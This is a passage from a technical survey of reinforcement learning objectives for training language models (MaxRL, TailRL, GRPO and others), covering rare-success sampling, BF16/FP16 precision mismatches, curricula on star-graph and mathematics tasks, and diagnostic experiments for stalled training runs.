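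The researchers tested two other objectives. Maximising √p, which gives a weight of 1/(2√p), did better than REINFORCE and GRPO, but MaxRL beat it on pass@128 with 128 times fewer rollouts. The other objective uses a weight of p(1 − p), which favours prompts of medium difficulty, and it barely improved on the random starting model. This objective and expected reward give the least weight to prompts with low success rates, and neither made much progress. But the weight does not explain the whole ranking, because at a success rate of 0.001 the √p objective has only half of GRPO's weight and still did better.

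The learning rate is a possible confound. At the start, every image has a success rate near 0.001, so each image's maximum-likelihood weight is about 1,000. Maximising the expected reward is therefore, at first, like maximum likelihood with a learning rate 1,000 times smaller. The experiments used a rate of 0.1 for every method, chosen after trying rates from 0.001 to 1, but REINFORCE would need a rate of about 100 to take equally large first steps. They also used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which does not enlarge small gradients as Adam does. A REINFORCE run with Adam would show how much of the stall was due to step size.

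The researchers caution that REINFORCE may have failed because the network started from scratch. In a pretrained language model, they found that REINFORCE produced noticeable gradients, though these were still small on hard prompts. Razin and colleagues' mixed classification task avoids the problem of a common scale, because 90% of its inputs started with a much higher success rate and RFT learned those.

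### Mazes and mathematics problems

The maze experiment tested whether more samples could make up for the choice of objective. Tajwar and colleagues generated a million different 17 × 17 mazes and trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to write out a path to the goal. A short phase of SFT ensured the model sometimes succeeded. They then ran 9,000 steps of RFT with 256 mazes per step and 4 to 128 rollouts per maze.

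RLOO with 128 rollouts did worse than MaxRL with 4, both on single attempts and on pass@k. Within the range tested, 32 times as many samples did not make up for RLOO's weaker objective. GRPO with 128 rollouts also did worse than MaxRL with 16.

A longer comparison ran for 20,000 steps, with 32 mazes per step and 128 rollouts per maze. It included other methods meant to preserve variety, such as PKPO, which maximises pass@k for a chosen k (here 16), and SELF, which trains more on problems with a low success rate.

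| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 |
| SELF | 46.1 | 87.5 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 |

After GRPO training, 256 attempts solved hardly more mazes than one attempt. The model solved each maze either nearly every time or almost never, so most groups contained only successes or only failures. The objective had thus created a sampling problem as well. MaxRL kept finding at least one correct path for more of the training mazes, so it had more successes to learn from. The final scores therefore reflect both this difference in sampling and the direct effect of each objective's weighting. Only a comparison from the same checkpoint would isolate the direct effect.

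Pass@1 is the expected reward that RLOO maximises, yet MaxRL scored higher on it by following a different gradient. Expected reward can therefore still be the right measure of success even when its gradient works poorly for training.

The same happened with a 360-million-parameter language model that Tajwar and colleagues trained for 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RLOO reached 27.5% on pass@1, GRPO 29.3% and MaxRL 33.2%. On pass@1024, MaxRL reached 83.4% and the other two about 49%. But RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30, so a short experiment would have ranked MaxRL below both.

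The largest experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, about 50,000 mathematics prompts, 16 rollouts per prompt and 1,000 steps. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. It had better pass@k than both GRPO and the original model in seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL for the same result.

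When the 4B models answered by majority vote over thousands of samples, MaxRL's advantage over GRPO was smaller on most benchmarks. MaxRL scored 74.0% on MATH-500 and GRPO scored 72.4%. On AIME 2025 they scored 26.7% and 23.3%, a difference of one question out of 30. On BeyondAIME, however, MaxRL scored 14.0%, while both GRPO and the original model scored 7.0%.

Tajwar and colleagues also drew 4,096 samples for each AIME 2025 question. The original model and the GRPO model each solved 23 questions at least once, and the MaxRL model solved 27. MaxRL was the only model to solve three of these, and it produced 15 correct solutions to them in 12,288 attempts. The original model gave these solutions a low probability, which the researchers regard as evidence of new abilities. However, solutions sampled from one model will usually have a lower probability under another. The original model might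 also be able to solve the three questions, but too rarely for a correct solution to appear in 4,096 samples.

### Extending the idea to graded rewards

MaxRL assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. A simple extension to graded rewards maximises the logarithm of the expected reward, but this helps little when most answers earn a middling score. In the earlier example, the grader gives 0.5 to every likely summary and 1 to a better kind that has a probability of 0.001. The expected reward is about 0.5, so taking its logarithm only doubles the gradient on the better kind, from 0.0005 to 0.001.

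Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by treating every reward level as a separate test. For rewards between 0 and 1, their method, TailRL, maximises the log-probability of exceeding a threshold τ, averaged over all thresholds:

J = ∫₀¹ log P(r > τ) dτ

In the summary example, all outputs exceed the thresholds below 0.5, and only the better kind exceeds the higher thresholds. TailRL weights these higher thresholds by 1/0.001, which raises the gradient on the better kind to about 0.5. With rewards of 0 and 1, every threshold is the same test and TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

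For a finite group, TailRL divides the credit at each threshold equally among the rollouts that exceed it. Suppose three rollouts each earn 0.1 and a fourth earns 0.9. All four share the first 0.1, so each receives 0.025. Only the fourth exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so it receives another 0.8, for a total of 0.825. Its weight would be 0.9/4, or 0.225, under expected reward.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared sampled and exact versions of this objective in an experiment on locating objects in photographs. The model chose a box from a finite set, and its reward was how much that box overlapped with the correct one, so they could compute the reward distribution exactly. With groups of 1,024 rollouts, TailRL closely followed the exact version, and it fell further behind with smaller groups. Even with 16 rollouts, it beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024.

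In a maze task with partial credit, the same researchers varied how often the starting model found a shortest path. When this rate was near 1%, TailRL, GRPO and RLOO performed similarly with 16 rollouts. As the rate fell towards 0.01%, GRPO and RLOO no longer learned reliably, while TailRL still improved. The choice of objective therefore mattered most when the best outcomes were rare but still obtainable.

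Another experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B to speed up slow programs. An incorrect program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speedup, so copying the input earned 1. At the start, 74.4% of the rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO, which aim to maximise expected reward, learned to copy the input. This raised correctness above 98% but left the average reward just below 1. TailRL produced more incorrect programs but reached an average reward of 2.92.

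### Objective and gradient in one table

We can arrange the results by objective and by how the experimenters obtained the gradient. GRPO belongs between the rows for expected reward and log-likelihood, because its weight on hard prompts is between theirs.

| | Exact gradient | Sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | RFT stalls on difficult inputs in the classification experiments (Razin and colleagues); a three-action policy takes over 7,000 steps to leave its second-best action (Mei and colleagues) | REINFORCE stays almost flat on ImageNet; RLOO with 128 rollouts does worse than MaxRL with 4 on mazes (*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*) |
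| Log-likelihood | SFT learns the same difficult inputs (Razin and colleagues); cross-entropy learns ImageNet; exact TailRL learns to locate objects (Ramasubramanian and colleagues) | MaxRL approaches cross-entropy on ImageNet with 1,024 or more rollouts; TailRL approaches its exact version; MaxRL makes no update from a group without a success |

The left column shows the effect of the objective without sampling noise, and the bottom row shows the effect of sampling under an objective that does not neglect rare successes. A flat curve for sampled expected reward does not identify the cause on its own. If the model learns with sampled log-likelihood and groups of the same size, the samples contained enough information and the problem was the expected-reward objective. If it learns with exact log-likelihood but not with the sampled version, the groups were too small. If it fails to learn even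 with exact log-likelihood, the likelier causes are a fault or a model that cannot represent the answer.

For a language model, the exact gradients in the left column usually can't be computed. Demonstrations can stand in for exact log-likelihood, but they also supply answers that the model might never have sampled. A very large number of rollouts from one checkpoint can approximate either exact gradient more closely, if they include enough successes.

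Theory supports the comparison in the left column for simple models. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* and *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* both show that a log-likelihood-type objective is concave for a softmax over linear features, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at an inferior peak. Expected reward is not concave in such models, but *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) notes that gradient ascent on it still reaches the best solution when the linear parameterisation is full-rank. Neither guarantee extends to deep networks.

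### Whether the logarithm is a better goal

Davis and Recht doubt that any of these objectives is better in principle. They show that several algorithms maximise an increasing function of the success rate p, averaged over prompts. The function is p itself for REINFORCE, close to log p for rejection sampling, and close to the arcsine of √p for GRPO. If GRPO divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation, the function would be close to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* independently proposes weights that correspond to log p and to the log-odds, along with two others that favour hard prompts.

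All these functions are highest when p is 1. If the model can learn every prompt perfectly, they all have the same best solution, and on a single prompt, maximising any of them is the same problem. Davis and Recht therefore see no reason to prefer any of them to plain p, and they compare the choice to one between two standard loss functions in classification.

Their argument is about where training would eventually end, and they accept that the choice may affect how it gets there. In the linear model, that effect made RFT about 100 times slower than SFT when the starting success rate was 0.001.

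The choice also matters when a model cannot solve every prompt. On the logarithmic scale, raising a success rate from 0.1% to 1.1% counts about 120 times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%, although both add equally to expected reward. A developer who cares about average accuracy on the training prompts might reasonably reject that weighting.

Davis and Recht also describe a way to estimate the gradient of log p without truncation. The trainer samples until it has a fixed number of successes, then averages their scores. At a success rate of 0.001, each success takes 1,000 rollouts on average. Changing the objective can remove the flatness, but following the new objective exactly requires many more samples.

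### The cost of favouring rare successes

On a single hard prompt, MaxRL's update is no noisier, relative to its size, than REINFORCE's, because when a group rarely contains more than one success, both methods update in the same direction and MaxRL's update is N times larger. The problem arises across the whole batch. At a success rate of 0.001 with 16 rollouts, a prompt contributes nothing in 98.4% of steps and a full-sized update in the rest. In a batch of 256 such prompts, about four would determine the update.

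Tajwar and colleagues saw signs of this in the maze task. Training could collapse with only four rollouts per maze and a small batch, so they used 256 mazes per step when they varied the number of rollouts. Subtracting the group's average score reduced the variance, especially in small groups, and the relative noise fell as the groups grew.

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) generalises the weight to p^(−γ) and derives an unbiased estimator for a truncated version. Setting γ to 0 gives expected reward, setting it to 1 gives MaxRL, and higher values favour hard prompts more than MaxRL does. The estimator multiplies the average score of the successes by a factor that depends on the number of successes. For one success among 32 rollouts, this factor is 0.03 at γ = 0, 0.2 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 1 and 16.5 at γ = 2.

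The variance of this estimator comes from the random number of successes and from differences between successful rollouts. Both parts grow with γ, and faster at low success rates. Zheng concludes from mathematics and stylised examples, without training runs, that maximum likelihood is not always the best choice. The best γ depends on the evaluation metric, how strongly each prompt responds to training, and the noise.

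Zheng also warns that a larger weight lengthens the update, so a method may look better only because it took larger steps. Zheng therefore proposes comparing objectives at the same update length. The same concern applies to the maze and Qwen3 experiments, where Tajwar and colleagues gave all methods the same learning rate. In the Qwen3 runs, MaxRL produced larger gradients than GRPO. In the maze, GRPO and RLOO fell so far behind that step size is unlikely to explain the whole result, but the experiments do not measure how much it contributed.

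Grading errors are a further problem, because an accepted wrong answer on a hard prompt looks like a rare success. Suppose the true success rate is 0.001 and the grader accepts 1% of wrong answers. It accepts 1.1% of all answers, and only one in eleven of those is correct. The accepted answers are just as unreliable under expected reward, but maximum likelihood gives the prompt a weight of 91 instead of 1. A prompt that the model never solves would have a weight of 100, even though every accepted answer would be wrong.

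Ordinary training can tolerate considerable noise in the rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, with errors added to the rewards. Final scores stayed within one percentage point of those from clean rewards at noise rates of up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. They warn that the losses could be larger, given the uncertainty in their measurements, and that the overall error rate does not fully describe the learning signal. The result may not carry over to objectives that give most of the weight to prompts with few true successes.

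Verifier errors that recur across prompts are more dangerous than isolated ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gave each of 64 prompts a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, then varied how many verifiers accepted the same wrong answer at a fixed overall error rate. Training suppressed wrong answers that only a few verifiers accepted and reinforced those that many accepted. When the prompts' gradients point in similar directions, a wrong answer spreads if the share of its probability that falls on prompts where it is accepted, weighted by how strongly the prompts affect one another, exceeds the model's success rate. A low success rate lowers this threshold, so it is worth checking some of the accepted answers on the hardest prompts before giving those prompts more weight.

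## Tests that fix how often the model succeeds at the start

An experimenter can't compute the exact gradient of a full-sized language model, but can choose training problems that the model already solves at a known rate. If the model solves every problem fairly often, an early stall is unlikely to come from a lack of successes. If it solves none, only a method that gets information from something other than successful attempts can learn.

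### Problems that the model solves 20% to 80% of the time

Qi and colleagues built a training set on which a sound algorithm should reach almost perfect accuracy. They used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to generate 40 answers to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. They kept the 1,460 problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. An algorithm passes the test if its accuracy on these training problems settles above a high threshold, such as 95%.

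This filter removes several causes of a stall. Even at the lower cut-off, a group of eight rollouts contains both a success and a failure 83% of the time. The reward standard deviation is between 0.4 and its maximum of 0.5, too large to force the expected gradient towards zero. The choice of objective also matters less, because maximum likelihood weights a problem at the lower cut-off only four times as heavily as one at the upper cut-off. The model has already produced a correct answer to every problem, so it can represent the answers. If training still fails, the likely causes are the algorithm, its settings and the software.

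### Failing in BF16 and passing in FP16

Qi and colleagues ran the test in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat, to rule out effects specific to one of them. In each iteration, they sampled eight rollouts for each of 64 problems and then took four gradient steps. They used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Method and number format | Highest training accuracy | Course of training |
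|---|---|---|
| GRPO, BF16 | 73% in VeRL, 84% in Oat | Collapsed after the peak |
| GRPO with token-level correction, BF16 | 82% in VeRL, 88% in Oat | Collapsed after the peak |
| GRPO with sequence-level correction, BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with importance weights, FP16 | 99% | Stable and fast |

The cause was the rounding mismatch between the rollout and training software. Small errors in the token probabilities can add up over a long answer. If every token's log-probability were off by 0.01 in a random direction, the total error over 5,000 tokens would typically be about 0.7, enough to double or halve the probability of the whole answer. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

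The corrections in the table multiply a rollout's contribution by the ratio of the probabilities that the two programs give it. The token-level correction computes a ratio for each token and caps it, which leaves some bias in the gradient. The sequence-level correction uses one ratio for the whole answer and discards answers whose ratio is above 3. This reduces the bias, but the ratio varies so much between answers that learning is slow. The final model also scored lower on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (34%) than the FP16 model (39%).

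Before any training, the model scored between 28% and 31% on AIME 2024 in BF16, FP16 and the more precise FP32, so BF16 did not simply make it worse at mathematics. Qi and colleagues also trained in BF16 with rollouts generated in FP32. This run did not collapse, although generation took nearly three times as long. BF16 gradients were therefore good enough for stable training when the rollouts came from a more precise engine.

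In FP16, the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the much smaller mismatch, which left little for the corrections to fix. They regard failing the test as a strong sign that the algorithm is unsuitable, but their results support a weaker conclusion. GRPO failed in BF16 but did about as well as the other methods in FP16, so a failure is evidence against the combination of algorithm, software and number format. The experimenter has to change one of them to find out which is responsible.

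### Removing only the mismatch

Switching to FP16 reduces the mismatch, but it also makes other calculations more precise. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a cleaner intervention, a rollout engine called VeXact. It performs the same low-level operations in the same order as the training software, so both give each token exactly the same probability.

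The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on Qi and colleagues' 1,460 problems. With VeXact, the training reward stayed near 0.93. With vLLM, a popular fast engine, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. Training with VeXact was also stable with two other random seeds and with a Llama model. These runs show that the mismatch alone can ruin training on a suitable set of problems.

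To catch problems early, many trainers monitor an estimate of how far each update has moved the model's probabilities. In the vLLM run, this estimate stayed close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

The reward of 0.93 is slightly below Qi and colleagues' suggested pass mark of 95%, but the comparison is not quite fair because they chose the problems for a different model. Qwen3-1.7B may have started with a success rate near 0 or 1 on some of them. Anyone who reuses the test with another model should sample and filter the problems again.

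### Numerical stalls on easy tasks

Most of these mathematics runs rose and then collapsed. A numerical fault can also make the reward curve nearly flat from the start. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) shows this with an almost trivial task. The reward was minus the number of tokens in the answer, so Qwen3-0.6B only had to learn to stop writing. Answers usually differ in length, so almost every group gives a clear signal.

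| Trainer's calculations | Rollout engine | Learned within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | Yes |
| FP32 | BF16 | No |
| FP32 | FP32 | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | Yes |

All these runs used a learning rate of 0.000001. In the second row, the average reward stayed between −101 and −96, while in the BF16 run it rose from −109 to −20.

The engineers traced the stall to clipping, which here removes a token's gradient once its probability appears to have moved by 20% in the desired direction. But the apparent change also includes rounding differences between the trainer and the rollout engine. If a token's log-probability is 0.25 higher in the trainer, the probability ratio is 1.28 before any learning, and clipping can remove the gradient. At the third step, clipping affected 13.5% of tokens in the mismatched run and 1.0% in the matched one.

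To test this explanation, the engineers kept the mismatch but widened the clipping range from 0.2 to 10, which almost eliminated clipping, and the model learned. It also learned when they removed the rounding difference from the ratio but still computed the gradient in FP32. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the correlation between mismatch and failure, because each run changes one step in the proposed causal chain.

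Training and rollouts don't always need to use the same number format. Qi and colleagues' run with BF16 training and FP32 rollouts was stable, and the Hugging Face task trained with mismatched formats when the learning rate was ten times higher. Whether a mismatch causes problems depends on the size of the rounding difference, its effect on clipping, and the speed of learning.

Rounding can also hide progress the optimiser has made. Training software usually stores the weights in FP32 and sends a BF16 copy to the rollout engine. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) point out that at a typical learning rate most updates are too small to reach the next BF16 value, so rounding removes them from the copy. In Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the copied weights changed at each step. The rollouts came from a model 50 to 150 steps behind.

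On 64 logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, a single update raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.84 when an FP32 model generated the answers, but accuracy stayed at 0.19 through three updates when the BF16 copy generated them. A reward curve from the BF16 copy would have looked like a failure to learn, even though the stored weights had improved.

The usual check, which compares the trainer's token probabilities with the rollout engine's, can miss this problem because the trainer's own BF16 calculation rounds the weights in the same way. Comparing the rollout engine with the unrounded FP32 weights reveals it. Gao and Gao's remedy is to round each weight up or down at random, so that the rounding is correct on average, and to compute the gradient on the rounded copy. The remedy was ahead by more than one percentage point in 18 of 25 pairs of runs, within one point in six and behind in one.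 Random rounding without the gradient change made training collapse, so a partial fix can be worse than the original problem.

### A graph search that the model never solves

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies the opposite situation, where the model starts with no observed successes. The task uses star graphs, which have a central node with several separate branches. The prompt lists the graph's connections and names the centre and the node at the end of one branch. The model has to write out the path between them and is rewarded only if the whole path is correct.

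Experimenters can adjust the number of branches in this task and the number of nodes on each path. The task requires almost no outside knowledge, so a missing fact or theorem cannot explain a failure. The main version, Degree-10-Path-10, has ten branches and paths of ten nodes. A model that could follow a branch without mistakes would solve it 10% of the time by picking one at random. The lack of any successes therefore suggests that the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could not reliably follow even one branch.

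Prakash and Buvanesh compared four methods:

| Method | Source of the learning signal | Result on Degree-10-Path-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation | Final rewards in a group of five rollouts | No successes |
| VinePPO | How much each reasoning step changes the current model's chance of success | No successes |
| Rewarding Progress | The final reward, plus how much each step changes a helper model's chance of success | No successes, even with stronger helpers |
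| Best-of-N-aware finetuning | Final rewards, weighted to make at least one of N answers correct | No successes, and unstable in some settings |

On Degree-3-Path-3, with three branches and paths of three nodes, the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, and all four methods learned the task. This makes a basic coding error in any of them unlikely. VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO, although each iteration took about five times as long. All four methods failed on the harder task, which could not have been predicted from a comparison on this easier one alone.

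When every rollout fails, Dr. GRPO leaves the model essentially unchanged, so the whole run is effectively one long test of the starting model. If no rollout succeeded in 1,000 iterations of at least 32 rollouts each, the average success rate would be below about 0.01%. Prakash and Buvanesh sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes rare tokens rarer, and cut off the least likely tokens at every step, so the true rate under these settings may even have been zero for some prompts.

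### Why denser rewards did not help

VinePPO and Rewarding Progress are meant to give feedback on individual reasoning steps. To score a step, VinePPO generates several continuations from before the step and several from after it. The step's advantage is the difference between the two average final rewards. If all the continuations fail, both averages are zero, so the advantage is zero and the step gets no feedback.

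Rewarding Progress can avoid this problem by using a helper model to generate the continuations. The usual helper is the best of four attempts by the starting model, but those attempts never succeeded here either. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore trained stronger helpers. One, trained on graphs with five branches and paths of five nodes, solved about 65% of the hard problems. Another, trained on a mixture of these graphs and the hard ones, solved about 85%. These helpers gave non-zero step advantages about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, but the model being trained still solved no problems. Its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters.

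Prakash and Buvanesh think the helpers were too different from the model. A step that is useful to a helper may be useless to the model if the model can't continue from it. The final reward was always zero, so the step advantages were also the only reward signal, and the model could follow them without getting closer to a correct path.

Some of the non-zero values may also have been noise, because each average came from only three continuations. If a helper had a 50% chance of success both before and after a useless step, the two averages would still differ 69% of the time. The share of non-zero advantages is therefore weak evidence of how often the feedback was right. A better check would use many more continuations on a sample of steps and compare the results with the three-continuation estimates.

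Best-of-N-aware finetuning failed differently. Unlike GRPO, it can update the model when all the answers are wrong, by making them less likely. For N = 8, each failed answer's weight approaches 7 as the failure rate approaches 1. But if almost every possible answer is wrong, making a random sample of them less likely gives the updates almost no consistent direction. Prakash and Buvanesh saw large negative gradients and increasingly long, repetitive answers. Capping the weights at 3 did not lead to success. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model kept training stable, but the model still learned nothing.

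This method also had trouble on Degree-5-Path-5, which Dr. GRPO could learn, so a lack of successes cannot entirely explain the method's failure on the hard task.

### Which easier problems helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data, mixing easier graphs with the hard ones in equal proportions.

| Added to Degree-10-Path-10 | Solved the hard problems? | Behaviour |
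|---|---|---|
| Degree-5-Path-5 | Yes | Learned to search longer paths across several branches |
| Degree-2-Path-5 | No | Often explored only two branches |
| Degree-5-Path-2 | No | Looked up the destination in the list of connections |
| All three | Yes | Learned every type, with training reward reaching 1.0 |

In the two unsuccessful mixtures, the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half. A rising average reward can hide complete failure on the hard problems, so the experimenter should plot the reward for each difficulty separately.

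An easier problem has to be solvable and require a method that also works on the hard problem. In Degree-5-Path-2, the destination is directly connected to the centre, so the model never has to follow a long branch. The explanation for Degree-2-Path-5 is less complete, because a model that correctly explored two of the ten branches in the hard graphs would still find the destination about 20% of the time, which should be enough for learning to begin. The model may also have failed to follow the hard graphs' longer branches.

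A helper model trained only on the easier Degree-5-Path-5 graphs reached about 65% on the hard task. The easier graphs therefore taught a skill that transferred to most of the hard problems, rather than just giving the model an occasional lucky success. Further training on the hard problems could then start from a high success rate.

This success shows that the model can represent a solution to the hard task, but not whether the original obstacle was too few samples or a vanishing gradient, because practice on easier graphs relieves both, as does a short phase of SFT. In a blog post on the same experiments, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report that SFT on successful solutions from a stronger model also helped on the graph task. They left SFT out of the main comparison to focus on methods for training without any successes.

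Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available difficulty because it removes the need to guess which easier problems will help. However, their evidence comes from one model and one artificial task. A mixture of mathematics or programming problems might contain many easy ones that take up rollouts without helping the model learn to solve the hard ones.

### Curricula for problems with no observed successes

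*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward was exactly zero for 156 steps because every group contained only failures. The remedy was an easier task, a curriculum to control problem difficulty during training, and a check before training for groups with both successes and failures. But making the first two changes together does not show which one was necessary.

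*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tests a curriculum on real mathematics problems. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each problem and labelled it "Beyond" if none was correct, though such a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%. They then ran three rounds of training. In each round, they measured difficulty again, ran SFT on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model, and then ran GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty.

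The experiment used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Across the five models, the number of cases in which 256 attempts produced no correct answer fell from 538 before training to 350 afterwards. The average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5.

Some of these changes could be due to chance, as in the replay experiment by Zhu and colleagues, but chance would move about as many problems in each direction. After the curriculum, 226 of the 538 unsolved cases had become solved and about 38 solved cases had become unsolved, a difference too large for chance to explain.

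The improvement was not uniform. On MATH500, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy from 20.3% to 46.2%, while the curriculum raised it only to 34.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the curriculum did better on the same benchmark, reaching 15.4% compared with 12.4% for ordinary GRPO.

The curriculum runs also received teacher solutions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of ordering problems by difficulty. The model could learn a useful method or answer format from even a few dozen demonstrations. Separating the effects would require one run with the same teacher solutions and randomly ordered problems, and another with the curriculum but no teacher solutions.

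*From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) describes another approach, which splits one hard problem into a sequence of subproblems, each with an answer that the grader can check. The model earns credit only for the correct answers before its first mistake. If it solves the first, second and fourth of four subproblems, it earns credit for the first two. This prevents it from earning rewards for later answers that do not follow from the earlier work.

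Unlike VinePPO's step advantages, these rewards do not depend on reaching the final answer. A rollout can earn credit for the first subproblem even if no rollout ever solves the last. These rewards help only if the model can solve the first subproblem and someone provides suitable subproblems with correct answers.

Testing *which* easy problems to include is harder in programming than in graph search, because there is no simple way to set a programming problem's difficulty. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares chains of easy, medium and hard programming problems derived from one another with a set of unrelated problems that has the same distribution of difficulty. The chains improved results on medium and hard problems, but the overall benefit was mild and depended on the design of the curriculum. If the difficulty had not been matched, the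 chains might have done better simply because they contained more problems that the model could already solve.

### What the cut-offs change

In the test by Qi and colleagues, the sampling problem is removed mainly by the 20% lower cut-off. To pass the filter, a problem needs at least eight successes in 40 attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has less than one chance in 100 million of passing, and one with a true rate of 10% has about a 4% chance. The final set may therefore contain a few problems with true success rates below the cut-off, but almost none with very rare successes.

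A lower cut-off would make the test more like ordinary training, but failures would be harder to interpret. At a success rate of 5%, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no success. Slow learning could then come from the algorithm or from the small groups.

The 80% upper cut-off keeps easy problems from inflating the result. If the model already solved half the training set every time, it could average 95% while still failing a tenth of its attempts at the other half. Even with the filter, the model could average 95% without ever solving 73 of the problems, if it solved all the others every time. Reporting the distribution of final success rates would reveal such a group.

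The filter fixes the success rate only at the start of training. A problem's success rate can fall from 20% towards zero if updates on other problems push the model in the wrong direction. Sampling correct answers then becomes an obstacle again. Logging the share of all-fail groups throughout the run helps to show whether this caused a late stall.

| Starting condition and result | What it supports | What remains possible |
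|---|---|---|
| 20% to 80% success, training passes | The algorithm, settings and software work when successes are common | Failure on rare successes, or poor transfer to new problems |
| 20% to 80% success, training fails | A fault in the algorithm, settings or software | Any of these, alone or together; successes may also have become rare during training |
| No observed successes, training fails | The method lacks usable information under these conditions | Too little sampling, a vanishing gradient, a faulty grader or a model that cannot represent the answer |
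| No observed successes, training succeeds | The model can represent the solution, and training found a usable signal | A rare success, transfer from easier problems, partial credit or outside demonstrations |

The two conditions leave out initial success rates between almost zero and 20%, where differences between objectives and group sizes should matter most. Ramasubramanian and colleagues covered part of this range with mazes, by varying how often the starting model found a shortest path. In the graph experiments, the problems with 20% success also had fewer branches and shorter answers, so success rate and difficulty changed together. A cleaner experiment would take several checkpoints with initial success rates of perhaps 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20% on the same Degree-10-Path-10 graphs, and train them all on those graphs. Partial training on Degree-5-Path-5 could produce these checkpoints.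 They would still differ in the skills they had learned, so a second set made with SFT could test whether learning begins at similar success rates.

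## Changing one factor at a time in a full training run

The usual way to investigate a stalled run is to restart it from a checkpoint with one setting changed and see whether the reward rises. This helps only if the possible causes of the stall would lead to different results.

### Learning rate, temperature and entropy bonus

Razin and colleagues ran such trials on the three datasets with the most low-variation inputs. They multiplied the learning rate by up to 1,000 and strengthened the entropy bonus. They also raised the temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax, to spread the probability more evenly. The table gives the average reward on the training inputs.

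| Training | NarrativeQA | ToTTo | CommonGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, default settings | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.164 |
| Learning rate × 10 | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Learning rate × 100 | 0.053 | 0.000 | 0.112 |
| Learning rate × 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.055 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.139 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.147 |
| Temperature 2.5 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.140 |
| Smallest increase in entropy bonus | 0.080 | 0.061 | 0.009 |
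| SFT alone | 0.493 | 0.305 | 0.224 |
| SFT, then RFT | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.265 |

No change to the RFT settings beat the default on any dataset, and stronger entropy bonuses did even worse than the smallest increase.

A higher learning rate should help if every update is too small. On NarrativeQA, it instead pushed the reward well below the pretrained model's 0.110. A vanishing gradient would explain this, because a higher learning rate also enlarges the updates from prompts whose gradients have not vanished. Noisy gradient estimates would explain it equally well, because larger steps amplify the noise. The trial is therefore evidence only against the steps being too small, and it did not cover rates between the default and ten times the default.

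Raising the temperature or adding an entropy bonus may not help even when a language model needs to try more varied outputs, because most of the extra variety is useless. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.998 and the correct answer 0.001, with the remaining 0.001 split equally among ten million nonsensical outputs. At a temperature of 2, each probability becomes proportional to its square root. The nonsensical outputs then have 99% of the probability, and the correct answer falls from 0.001 to 0.0003. Razin and colleagues expected both methods to fail for this reason.

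If one of these methods had worked, poor exploration would have been a likely cause, although an entropy bonus can help even when the gradient is exact. Their failure does not rule out poor exploration, because the added randomness may never have reached a good answer. Razin and colleagues checked individual NarrativeQA inputs after these runs and found that the methods had not reduced the number with a small reward standard deviation, as they needed to.

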